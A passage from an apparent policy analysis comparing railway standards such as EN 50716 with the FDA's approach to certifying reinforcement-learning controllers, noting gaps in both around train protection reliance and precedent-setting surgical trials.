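The railway rules are clearer, and they steer developers towards a safe design. A supplier can use RL in the ATO layer and leave ATP unchanged. A surgical developer cannot separate the useful function from the dangerous one in this way, so a rule like EN 50716 would keep learned policies out of almost all surgery, including operations for patients who have no surgeon nearby. The FDA's case-by-case approach suits surgery better, but a manufacturer cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

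The most important gap in the railway rules is at Basic Integrity, where none of the standard's ratings limits how often a learned controller may rely on automatic train protection (ATP) or requires a test on slippery rails. A railway could follow the standard and still put a poor controller into service. A lot therefore depends on whether the assessment body asks about both.

If the FDA authorises a surgical clip policy by the De Novo route, later manufacturers can claim that their policies are substantially equivalent to it. The trial supporting that first application could then influence the FDA's expectations for years, including how many operations a trial needs, which patients it enrols and how it accounts for the surgeon's corrections.
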